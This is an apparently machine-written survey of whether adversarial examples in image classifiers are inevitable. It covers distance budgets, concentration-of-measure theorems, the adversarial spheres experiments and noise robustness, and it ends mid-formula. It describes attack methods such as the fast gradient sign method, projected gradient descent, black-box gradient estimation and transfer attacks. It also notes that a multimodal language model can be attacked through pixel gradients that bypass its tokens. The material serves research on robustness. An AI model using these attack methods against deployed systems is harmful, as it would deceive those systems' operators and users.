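# Input dimension and whether adversarial examples are inevitable

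## Adversarial examples, distances and dimension

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. The best-known cases are photographs. *Can We Rely on AI?* (Higham, 2023) shows a picture that SqueezeNet, a small image network, correctly labels a golden retriever, next to a copy that looks the same to a person but that SqueezeNet labels a cabbage butterfly. Researchers have studied such images since 2013 and built many defences. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that image classifiers are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

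One proposed reason for adversarial examples is that inputs have so many dimensions. An image consists of many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them slightly at once. Several theorems show, under particular assumptions about the data, that adversarial examples must exist once inputs have enough dimensions. Others describe data for which a classifier could avoid them. It is harder to apply this reasoning to text, because a language model reads a sequence of discrete symbols, and an attacker can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount.

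### A classifier as a division of space

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its input dimension n is three times its pixel count. An image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has n = 150,528. After scaling, each value lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), so the image is a point in an n-dimensional cube.

A classifier labels every point of that cube, including the vast majority that look like television static, and so divides the cube into regions, one per label. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) sets up the problem this way. A correctly labelled photograph has an adversarial example if a region with a different label lies within the distance the attacker can move it.

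Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a small change to an image can nearly always make a neural network misclassify it. They used optimisation to find the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Random noise is far less damaging. Even when noise made handwritten digits hard to read, about half were still classified correctly.

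The usual tool for finding these changes is the input gradient. During training, a network adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. The same algorithm can compute how fast the loss changes with each input value, which tells an attacker which way to push every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one step. Their fast gradient sign method adds ε to every value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from every value whose gradient is negative:

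x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The method needs only one pass of backpropagation and reliably fooled a wide variety of models. It works better than random noise because noise changes some input values in ways that raise the loss and others in ways that lower it, so the effects mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes all raise the loss and add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for small ε, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. How that sum grows with image size depends on the network and is a separate question from the geometry of the cube.

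### Distances and budgets

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the change, x′ − x. Three distances cover most of the literature:

- ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.
- ℓ∞ distance is the largest single coordinate of δ, ignoring sign.
- ℓ0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ from zero.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make in whichever distance applies. A common choice for small colour images is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, meaning that every value may move by up to eight brightness levels. (One level, 1/255, is the finest step an 8-bit image can record.)

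These distances behave very differently as n grows. Suppose every value moves by the same amount ε∞. The ℓ∞ distance is ε∞ whatever the size of the image, but the ℓ2 distance is ε∞ · √n. The general rule, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use to compare attacks across image sizes, is

ε_p = ε∞ · n^(1/p)

for an ℓp distance, where p = 2 gives the Euclidean case. For the 224×224 image, √n is about 388, so a change of one brightness level in every value has ℓ2 length 388/255, or about 1.52. Here is the same sum for three standard datasets:

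| Images | n | ℓ2 length, one level everywhere | ℓ2 length, eight levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28, grey) | 784 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 32×32) | 3,072 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (photographs, at 224×224) | 150,528 | 1.52 | 12.2 |

Whether larger images are "easier to attack" can depend on what stays fixed. An ℓ2 budget of 1.52 lets an attacker change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by seven levels, but every value of an ImageNet image with 150,528 values by only one. The attacker could instead change just two of the ImageNet image's values from black to full brightness (length √2, about 1.41) and leave the other 150,526 alone.

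Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare images at different resolutions using the mean squared error per value, which is ε²/n for an ℓ2 budget ε. Because this measure divides by n, changing every value by one level (1/255) gives an error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at any image size. An error of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a typical change of a quarter of a level.

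Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue for holding the change per value constant across image sizes. This keeps the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the change the same, so it could match a fixed threshold of human perception. They concede that finding a distance that really tracks perception is a separate problem. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photograph of an ox, in which an ℓ∞ change visibly spoils the smooth sky, while an ℓ0 change confined to a small set of pixels disappears into the grass.

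### Three definitions

Papers also disagree about what the changed input has to achieve. Let h(x) be the classifier's label for x and c(x) the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions by what each one compares with h(x′):

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer has changed.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.
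- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the changed input itself.

The definitions all agree when the classifier was right about the original input, h(x) = c(x), and the change was too small to alter the true label, c(x′) = c(x). Both conditions nearly hold for an accurate classifier and a change that people cannot see, so experimenters seldom worry about which definition they use.

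The choice of definition matters a great deal for theorems. A perfect classifier, one with h = c everywhere, has no error region, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. It can still have many under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. For example, one faint stroke may turn a scrawled 1 that looks almost like a 7 into an actual 7. The perfect classifier correctly changes its answer, but both definitions count this as a successful attack.

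An imperfect classifier can also look robust under one definition and fragile under another. Diochnos and colleagues studied a toy problem in which inputs are random strings of bits and a rule answers "yes" only if every bit on its list is 1. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule lists four. About half of the 100 bits will be 0 in a random string, so by their formula an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer. The attacker needs at most five flips to reach the error region, because setting the true rule's four bits to 1 makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule usually still answers "no".

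Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason. Several impossibility theorems also use it. They start from a classifier with some errors and apply concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set holding at least half the probability. The definition is hard to use in practice because nobody has true labels for the changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, so experiments generally use the original's label instead. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also compares with the original's true class, which allows it to cover perfect classifiers. This makes it a corrupted-instance result, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues classify it under prediction change.

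Some researchers don't require the change to be small. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now prefers to apply it to any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake (*Defense Against the Dark Arts*, 2018). That definition is sensible for security work, but questions about dimension require a measure of distance and a limit on the size of the change.

### Input dimension and intrinsic dimension

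The n values of a photograph do not vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, and almost every random setting of the pixels looks like noise. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which its members vary. Repeating each pixel of every image in a 2×2 block multiplies n by four but does not change the intrinsic dimension.

Estimates put the intrinsic dimension of image datasets far below n. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from how quickly the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour grows with k. This distance grows more slowly in a space with more dimensions. Their estimates were 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where n is 150,528, and 7 to 13 for MNIST.

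These figures are probably too low, because methods based on neighbours need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and no dataset is that large. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They add a little noise to an image and compute the direction in which the model would correct it. Near the data, that direction is perpendicular to the directions in which real images vary. Subtracting the number of independent perpendicular directions from n gives the intrinsic dimension. On artificial data with 10 and 50 true dimensions, the method returned 11 and 51. For MNIST, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for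 the digit 9, roughly ten times the neighbour-based figures. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but even 152 is less than a fifth of MNIST's 784 input dimensions.

The gap matters because the attacker can move in all n directions. Most of them lead away from anything that resembles a natural image, and the training data give little information about how a classifier should behave there.

### Tokens, activations and images in a language model

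A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a learned vector of real numbers for each token, and its layers transform these vectors. Such vectors are the model's activations. The computation after the lookup is continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the activations. An attacker who can only type cannot follow that gradient directly, because a small step along it usually lands between the vocabulary's vectors, at a point that corresponds to no text.

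The remaining option is to swap whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt can be changed by a single token in about a million ways, none of them obviously smaller than the others. The natural distance is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ and is the counterpart of ℓ0.

Many language models that accept images use an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors, and take its output as activations alongside those from the text. A well-known encoder is part of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to place an image and its description close together in the same vector space. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, noted that data fed in as activations bypasses the tokens. The path from pixels to output is then continuous, so an attacker can use the input gradient to alter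 the picture, as with an ordinary image classifier. The attacker still controls only the pixels, and the encoder determines which activations those pixels can produce.

### Existence, size and search

There are three separate questions about adversarial examples: whether one exists within a given budget, how large the smallest successful change is, and how hard it is to find. A result about one often tells us little about the others. The definitions above only require that a suitable x′ exist. Diochnos and colleagues stress that finding it might still be computationally infeasible.

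The difficulty of the search depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with the model's weights (a "white box") gets the whole input gradient from one backward pass, whatever n is. An attacker who can only send queries and read the answers (a "black box") has to estimate the gradient. One simple method, which Higham describes, is to change one value at a time and watch the output. This takes n + 1 queries per gradient, or 150,529 for a 224×224 image. A high input dimension therefore makes the work harder for a black-box attacker using this method, even if it also brings the nearest adversarial example closer. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's goal, since a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer is enough for an untargeted attack.

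Experiments tend to mix the question of whether an adversarial example exists with the question of whether an attack can find one. Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. No one can check every change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues explain that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause the model to misclassify some of those inputs.

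Attackers who can only query a model can also avoid the work of estimating its gradients. Szegedy and colleagues found that an image that fools one network often fools others with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore compute the change on their own model, using full access to its weights, and send only the finished image to the target.

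## Why small error regions lie close to most points on a sphere

Many theorems about adversarial examples rest on concentration of measure, which means that almost every point is close to any set that holds at least half the probability. This is easiest to see on the surface of a sphere, where the argument needs only one classical inequality and researchers can generate unlimited data to train real networks.

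### Expanding half a sphere

The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. The ε-expansion of a region A of the sphere is the set of all points on the sphere within distance ε of A, including A itself. If A is a classifier's error region, its ε-expansion consists of the points that the classifier already gets wrong and those that an attacker can push into an error by moving them at most ε.

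Regions of the same size can expand at very different rates. Thousands of specks scattered evenly over the sphere soon merge and cover everything, while a single compact region grows only at its edge. Lévy's isoperimetric inequality identifies the slowest case. If A covers at least half the sphere, its ε-expansion is at least as large as the ε-expansion of a half sphere. A bound for the half sphere therefore holds for every region that covers at least half, however irregular. Shafahi and colleagues use the following one: expanding a half sphere by ε leaves out at most

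√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. The distance here runs along the surface. The straight-line ℓ2 distance is never longer, so the bound holds for ℓ2 budgets as well. These are the shares of the sphere that it allows to remain uncovered:

| n | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 38% | 8.7% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 34% | 5.2% | 0.003% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 1.3% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻²⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

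The first entry is uninformative because a half sphere leaves out only 50% even before any expansion. At n = 100, an attacker needs a budget of about 0.3 times the radius to reach 99% of the sphere from any half of it. At n = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 0.05 times the radius is almost enough.

A point on the sphere has n coordinates whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/n, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, which is 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.018 for n = 3,072. A cut where the first coordinate is zero divides the sphere in half, and nearly every point lies within a few multiples of 1/√n of that cut. The same is true of a cut that halves the sphere in any other direction.

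A good classifier's error region covers far less than half the sphere, but expanding it by a small distance is enough to cover half. Of all regions of a given size, a spherical cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut, grows most slowly. For large n, each coordinate of a random point approximately follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore begins at a height of 2.33/√n above the equator, or 0.042 for n = 3,072. Expanding the cap by 0.042 brings it to the equator, and another 0.05 makes it cover more than 98% of the sphere.

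### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a dataset to which this geometry applies exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must decide which sphere it came from. It can do this perfectly by comparing the point's distance from the origin with a threshold such as 1.15. Most of the experiments used n = 500.

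The first network was an ordinary one with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors, which puts its true error rate below about 3 in 10 million on each sphere with 95% confidence.

They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps along the input gradient and returns to the allowed set after each one. Here the allowed set was the sphere, so the attack rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This meant that the true label never changed and every result was a point the data could have included, so any error the attack found counts under the error-region definition.

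Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The effect depended on the input dimension n. With n between 10 and 90, the attack found no errors after enough training, though this doesn't prove that none existed. At n = 100, the average distance to an error settled at around 0.7.

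A simpler network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors near most points. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² average 1/n, so for a typical point the left-hand side is close to the average of the coefficients. The network will usually be right if that average is in range, even when many individual coefficients are not. The attacker can move the point towards a direction whose coefficient is above 1.

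This happened when Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on one million points. It made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were out of range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). With 50 million training points, every coefficient was in range and the network had no errors on either sphere. But when ordinary training continued for 1,000 steps from a perfect starting point, the attack could find errors again, because training reduces the average loss, which can fall while the worst-case loss rises.

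### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, and let d be the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error. The argument has three steps:

1. Of all error regions with share μ, a spherical cap gives the largest d. This follows from a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman.
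2. The cap begins at a height of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p.
3. Almost every point has a height close to zero, so its distance to the cap is roughly the height at which the cap begins.

For large n, this gives

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, approximately,

for any model at all. (The paper's proof sketch has an extra factor of √2, but simulated caps match the formula without it.)

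For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and √500 is 22.4, so the average distance to an error is at most about 0.104. Doubling this limit would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000, which is 6,000 times lower. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23.

Trained networks came close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models, with four runs for each combination of three architectures and five training-set sizes. The architectures were the two described above and an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. At various points in training, they used a million random points to estimate the error rate and 100 attacks to estimate the distance to the nearest error. All three architectures stayed near the curve for a spherical cap. Some appeared slightly above it because the estimates were noisy and the attack does not always find the nearest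 error. The comparison leaves out the most accurate models, which made too few errors for their error rates to be measured.

On this dataset, a small ordinary error rate is enough to explain the adversarial examples. The networks' errors were already almost as far from typical points as errors of that total size can be, so a defence would gain little by rearranging them and has to make the error region enormously smaller.

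### Perfect classifiers and real digits

The theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable, even on the spheres. The quadratic network trained on 50 million points classified every point on them correctly, so an attack that stays on the spheres cannot succeed against it. That alone does not rule out errors just off the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) showed that a modest amount of data can be enough to build a nearly perfect classifier that also withstands small changes in any direction. The method uses the distances between random points, which are also highly predictable when n is large. Two points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. If the method links every pair closer than about 1.49, the inner points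 all join together and the outer points stay isolated. Moving a point by up to 0.0375 does not change this pattern, and the share of points for which the method fails shrinks exponentially with n. High dimension helps the defender here, but the method requires knowing a good deal about the data in advance.

The distance of 0.18 is best compared with the gap between the spheres, which is only 0.3. Even the ideal classifier, with its threshold at 1.15, changes its answer if an attacker moves a point on the inner sphere straight outwards by 0.15. The trained network's errors are remarkable because they are on the data sphere, where the correct answer is clear.

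Real images do not spread evenly in all directions as points on a sphere do. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether this matters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They defined an artificial error region as everything beyond a flat cut across the direction in which the images vary most, and placed the cut so that 1% of the images fell inside the region. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. A network with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, had a higher error rate of 1.4% but an estimated average distance of 5.0. On MNIST, a small error rate does not force errors to be close to most images, and a defence can move errors much further away without making the model more accurate.

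The spheres also differ from photographs in intrinsic dimension. Each sphere has n − 1 dimensions, so only one direction leads off it. Photographs have an intrinsic dimension far below n. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples to the many directions that lead away from such data.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) could separate the two explanations because it used generated images. Each was a 60×60 drawing of a curve, and the task was to decide whether the curve crossed itself. After training on 66 million drawings, the network was 98.75% accurate. Adversarial pixel changes with an ℓ2 distance of 0.15 cut this to 12.86%. When the attacker could change only the parameters of the curve, so every result was still a valid drawing, accuracy never fell below 94.8%, and the remaining errors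 were mostly on drawings that people also found hard. Nearly all of this network's adversarial examples were therefore outside the data distribution, where the sphere theorem does not apply.

In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) concludes that sphere geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The evidence from digits and drawings supports this conclusion.

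### Errors under random noise

The sphere theorem requires a distribution whose geometry is known, and nobody knows the distribution of photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) by studying random noise around one photograph at a time. They added an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The resulting images lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the original, so the geometry applies to them regardless of how photographs are distributed.

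Suppose first that the decision boundary near the photograph is flat. If the model gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is exactly

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. This distance does not depend on the input dimension n, but the length of the noise does. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away from the original, closer than the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54 away, so a 1% error rate at that distance implies an error at about 1/24 of the distance.

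Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the σ at which a model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but individual images could be far from it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at the label "miniature poodle" found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

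They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. It implies that, for any model, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). The five networks they tested were already close to this limit. The inequality doesn't guarantee that there is an error near the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, a model could be correct everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies, and nearly all noisy copies would be close to an error, but the clean image would be 5.7 away from one. The evidence that clean images are also vulnerable therefore comes from the measurements.

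The link between robustness to small changes and accuracy in noise has a known exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to each pixel, but in noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which is not close to flat. Earlier work had found that the network learned to round pixels to black or white.

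Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, emphasise how rarely noise causes errors. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise is a random point within distance δ of the image, they prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, this is about 1 in 10 million. In the experiments, an attack fooled a standard ImageNet network on 94.2% of images. When 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times as long as the attack, were tried on each of those images, only 2.5% of the images were ever misclassified.

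This is compatible with the findings of Ford and colleagues. With a flat boundary, noise must be about 24 times as long as the smallest attack to cause a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long on a 224×224 image, so noise ten times as long is far too short. But the flat model isn't exact. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, noise ten times as long as the attack found an error for about 40% of the attackable images, far more than the bound allows. Either the boundaries are curved at that scale or the attack, which searched along only one direction, overestimated the distance to the nearest error.

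The two groups disagree more about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found a moderate gain in robustness. Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. However, they counted an image as vulnerable if any change up to length 5 fooled the network, so their test could have missed a modest improvement. In the curve drawings of Kindermans and Staats, training with noise removed about 90% of adversarial errors. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) instead added noise to a network's activations, and found that noise modelled on the network's responses to noisy images protected it about as well as noise modelled on its responses to attacks.

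When the model is running, randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. In the two-class case of the guarantee that Zhao presents, if a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning label, no change shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. For p = 99% and σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, which is also the distance to the nearest error if the boundary is flat. Sutton and colleagues object that random samples almost never reveal a network's adversarial examples. This is a problem for testing the original network with noise, but the guarantee applies to the majority vote and does not require finding those examples.

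## Theorems that cover every classifier, and the data that escape them

The sphere theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Broader results from 2018 show that, for certain kinds of data, nearly every input has an adversarial example no matter which classifier is used. Some apply even to a classifier that never makes an ordinary mistake. Each proof depends on an assumption about how widely the data spread, and later work describes data that don't satisfy it.

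### The density bound and the safe set

Shafahi and colleagues use U, the highest value of a class's probability density, to measure how tightly the class is packed. The cube of possible images has volume 1, so a class spread evenly over all of it has U = 1, the lowest possible value. A class spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube has U = 1,000. A region of volume v holds at most a fraction U · v of the class, whatever the class's shape.

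The proof has four steps:

1. Pick a class whose label fills at most half the cube. At most one class can fail this condition.
2. All the other labels together then fill at least half the cube. Expand that set by the budget ε.
3. The points it still does not reach form the safe set. They have the right label, and no change of length ε or less can alter it. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube limits the volume of this set to exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
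4. The safe set therefore holds at most U times that share of the class.

A random member of the class is unsafe, meaning that it is already misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out.

Step 3 is indirect because nobody knows which shapes expand most slowly in a cube. For normally distributed points, the slowest shape is known to be a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat cut. Shafahi and colleagues therefore turn normal points into uniform ones by replacing each coordinate with the share of the normal distribution that lies below it. This function is never steeper than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. Expanding a set by ε in the cube then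 adds at least as much probability as expanding its counterpart by 2.5ε among the normal points.

If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, then U = 2, and for ε = 1 the formula leaves at most 1.4% of a class's points safe. The input dimension n does not appear in this calculation, but it matters because the same ℓ2 length allows less change per value in a larger image. Spread evenly, a change of length 1 moves each value of an MNIST image by about nine brightness levels, but each of the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by two-thirds of a level.

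Spreading the change evenly across the pixels may not work, however. Suppose the two classes differ only in whether one pixel's value is above or below 0.5. Every image is within 0.5 of the boundary, but the attacker has to make the whole change to that pixel, which might have to move by 127 levels. The theorem limits the length of the change, not how visible it is. In this example the changed image also belongs to the other class, but the new label still counts as a success for the attacker under the theorem.

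The same example shows why the ℓ∞ version is weak. The ℓ∞ distance is never larger than the ℓ2 distance, so the formula still holds when ε limits each value separately. But ε = 1 would let the attacker replace the entire image, and at the common budget of 8/255 the formula gives no guarantee. A tighter form of the proof guarantees that about 6% of the points are unsafe when U = 2. In the one-pixel example, 6% is also the true figure, because the attack works only on images whose deciding pixel is within eight levels of the threshold, so no better general guarantee is possible for two such classes. Having more classes can strengthen the guarantee. With 1,000 labels, the region assigned to at least one label fills no more than a thousandth of the cube, and if its class fills that region evenly, the guarantee rises to about 23%.

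Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the unit sphere, using the half-sphere bound. If V is the highest density of a class relative to an even spread, the unsafe share is at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Here n appears in the exponent because the radius stays at 1 as the dimension grows. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, at least 98% of a class's points would be unsafe even if its peak density were 100,000 times the uniform density.

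A classifier could try to avoid adversarial examples by answering "don't know" on most of the cube. The attacker can still push an image into the "don't know" region, which prevents a correct answer without producing a wrong label. The proof also doesn't show how to find adversarial examples, but for some spaces *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time when the classifier's error rate is not negligible.

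### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs may lie on a surface with fewer than n dimensions. Such a surface has no volume, so U is infinite and the cube theorem gives no guarantee. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) avoids this problem by assuming that a generator turns k random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution, into a picture, as many image-generating networks do. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving its k inputs by a distance r changes the picture by at most L · r.

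The proof takes place among the generator's inputs. Each label corresponds to a region of that k-dimensional space. If no label covers more than half the probability, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality puts nearly every point close to a region with a different label. The generator turns this short step into a change to the picture that is at most L times as long. The share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

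1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)),

which is 83% for η = 2L.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the length of a typical picture. If the pictures are scaled so that their average length matches that of the generator's input vectors, about √k, then for L = 1 the change is a fifth of a typical picture's length when k = 100 and a fiftieth when k = 10,000. The dimension that matters in this theorem is k, not the number of pixels, and k is closer to the intrinsic dimension of the data than to n.

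The changed picture also comes from the generator, so it is part of the data, and the theorem applies to people as it does to any other classifier. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if small changes cannot fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. The images could instead come from a separate generator for each class, so the pictures of one class need not shade gradually into those of another.

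They compared the theorem with real networks, using generators with k = 100 trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of the images change label within a distance of 10% of the image's length. The measured distance for an ordinary network was 0.02%. Adversarial training raised it to 0.2%, while the error rate rose from 3.9% to 16.0%. The theorem's limit was thus 50 times the distance measured for the more robust network, so the theorem explains little of that network's fragility. A conservative estimate of smoothness may account for part of the gap. When they measured changes in the generator's inputs, where smoothness plays no part, the distances for the networks on both datasets were within a factor of about two to six of the limit.

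One defence is to replace each input with the closest picture the generator can make and classify that picture instead. The classifier's resistance to arbitrary pixel changes is then at least half its resistance to changes that stay within the data distribution. A good enough generator could therefore remove most of the weakness to images outside the distribution, but not to images within it. Attacks can also transfer between models. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the pictures, and no label covers more than ½ − δ of the probability. Then for at least the share of pictures given above minus 2δ, some single change alters both classifiers' labels. If they disagree on 1% of pictures, that is 81% at η = 2L.

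### Error regions in any concentrated space

The argument does not depend on the convenient geometry of cubes and normal distributions. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove that any concentration of measure is enough, provided the classifier has an error region of some size.

The error region may be small, so the proof expands it twice. Suppose the region holds 1% of the probability, and that expanding any set with at least half the probability by a distance b leaves out less than 1%. The first expansion of the error region by b must then cover at least half the probability. Otherwise, the points left out would hold more than half, and expanding that set by b would cover more than 99% and so overlap the error region. This is impossible, because every point left out lies further than b from the error region. The second expansion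 by b therefore covers more than 99% of the probability.

On a uniform cube, b is about 1.21, so the two expansions add up to 2.42. That is an average of 1.6 levels per value for an image with 150,528 values. An isoperimetric inequality specific to the cube gives 1.86 instead of 2.42. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that their method has worse constants but applies much more widely.

It covers all Lévy families, which are sequences of spaces that become more concentrated as the dimension rises. Spheres, cubes, normal distributions, rotations, permutations and strings of independent symbols all qualify. In what they call normal Lévy families, with typical distances of order n, expanding a half by b leaves out at most

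k₁ · exp(−k₂b²/n)

for some constants k₁ and k₂. A change of order √n is therefore enough to reach the error region from almost anywhere. Its share of the probability can even shrink as n grows, as long as it shrinks no faster than a power of n.

This theorem assumes that the data distribution is concentrated when all the classes are taken together. Classes with wide gaps between them break this assumption. If half of all images are cats, half are dogs, and no dog is near any cat, then the cats form a set with probability one half that is far from every dog. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated.

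### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label has a smaller target. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the cube theorem to this case, again by expanding twice. They assume that every label fills at least a fixed share V₀ of the cube, however large n is. Expanding the target label's region by slightly more than

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

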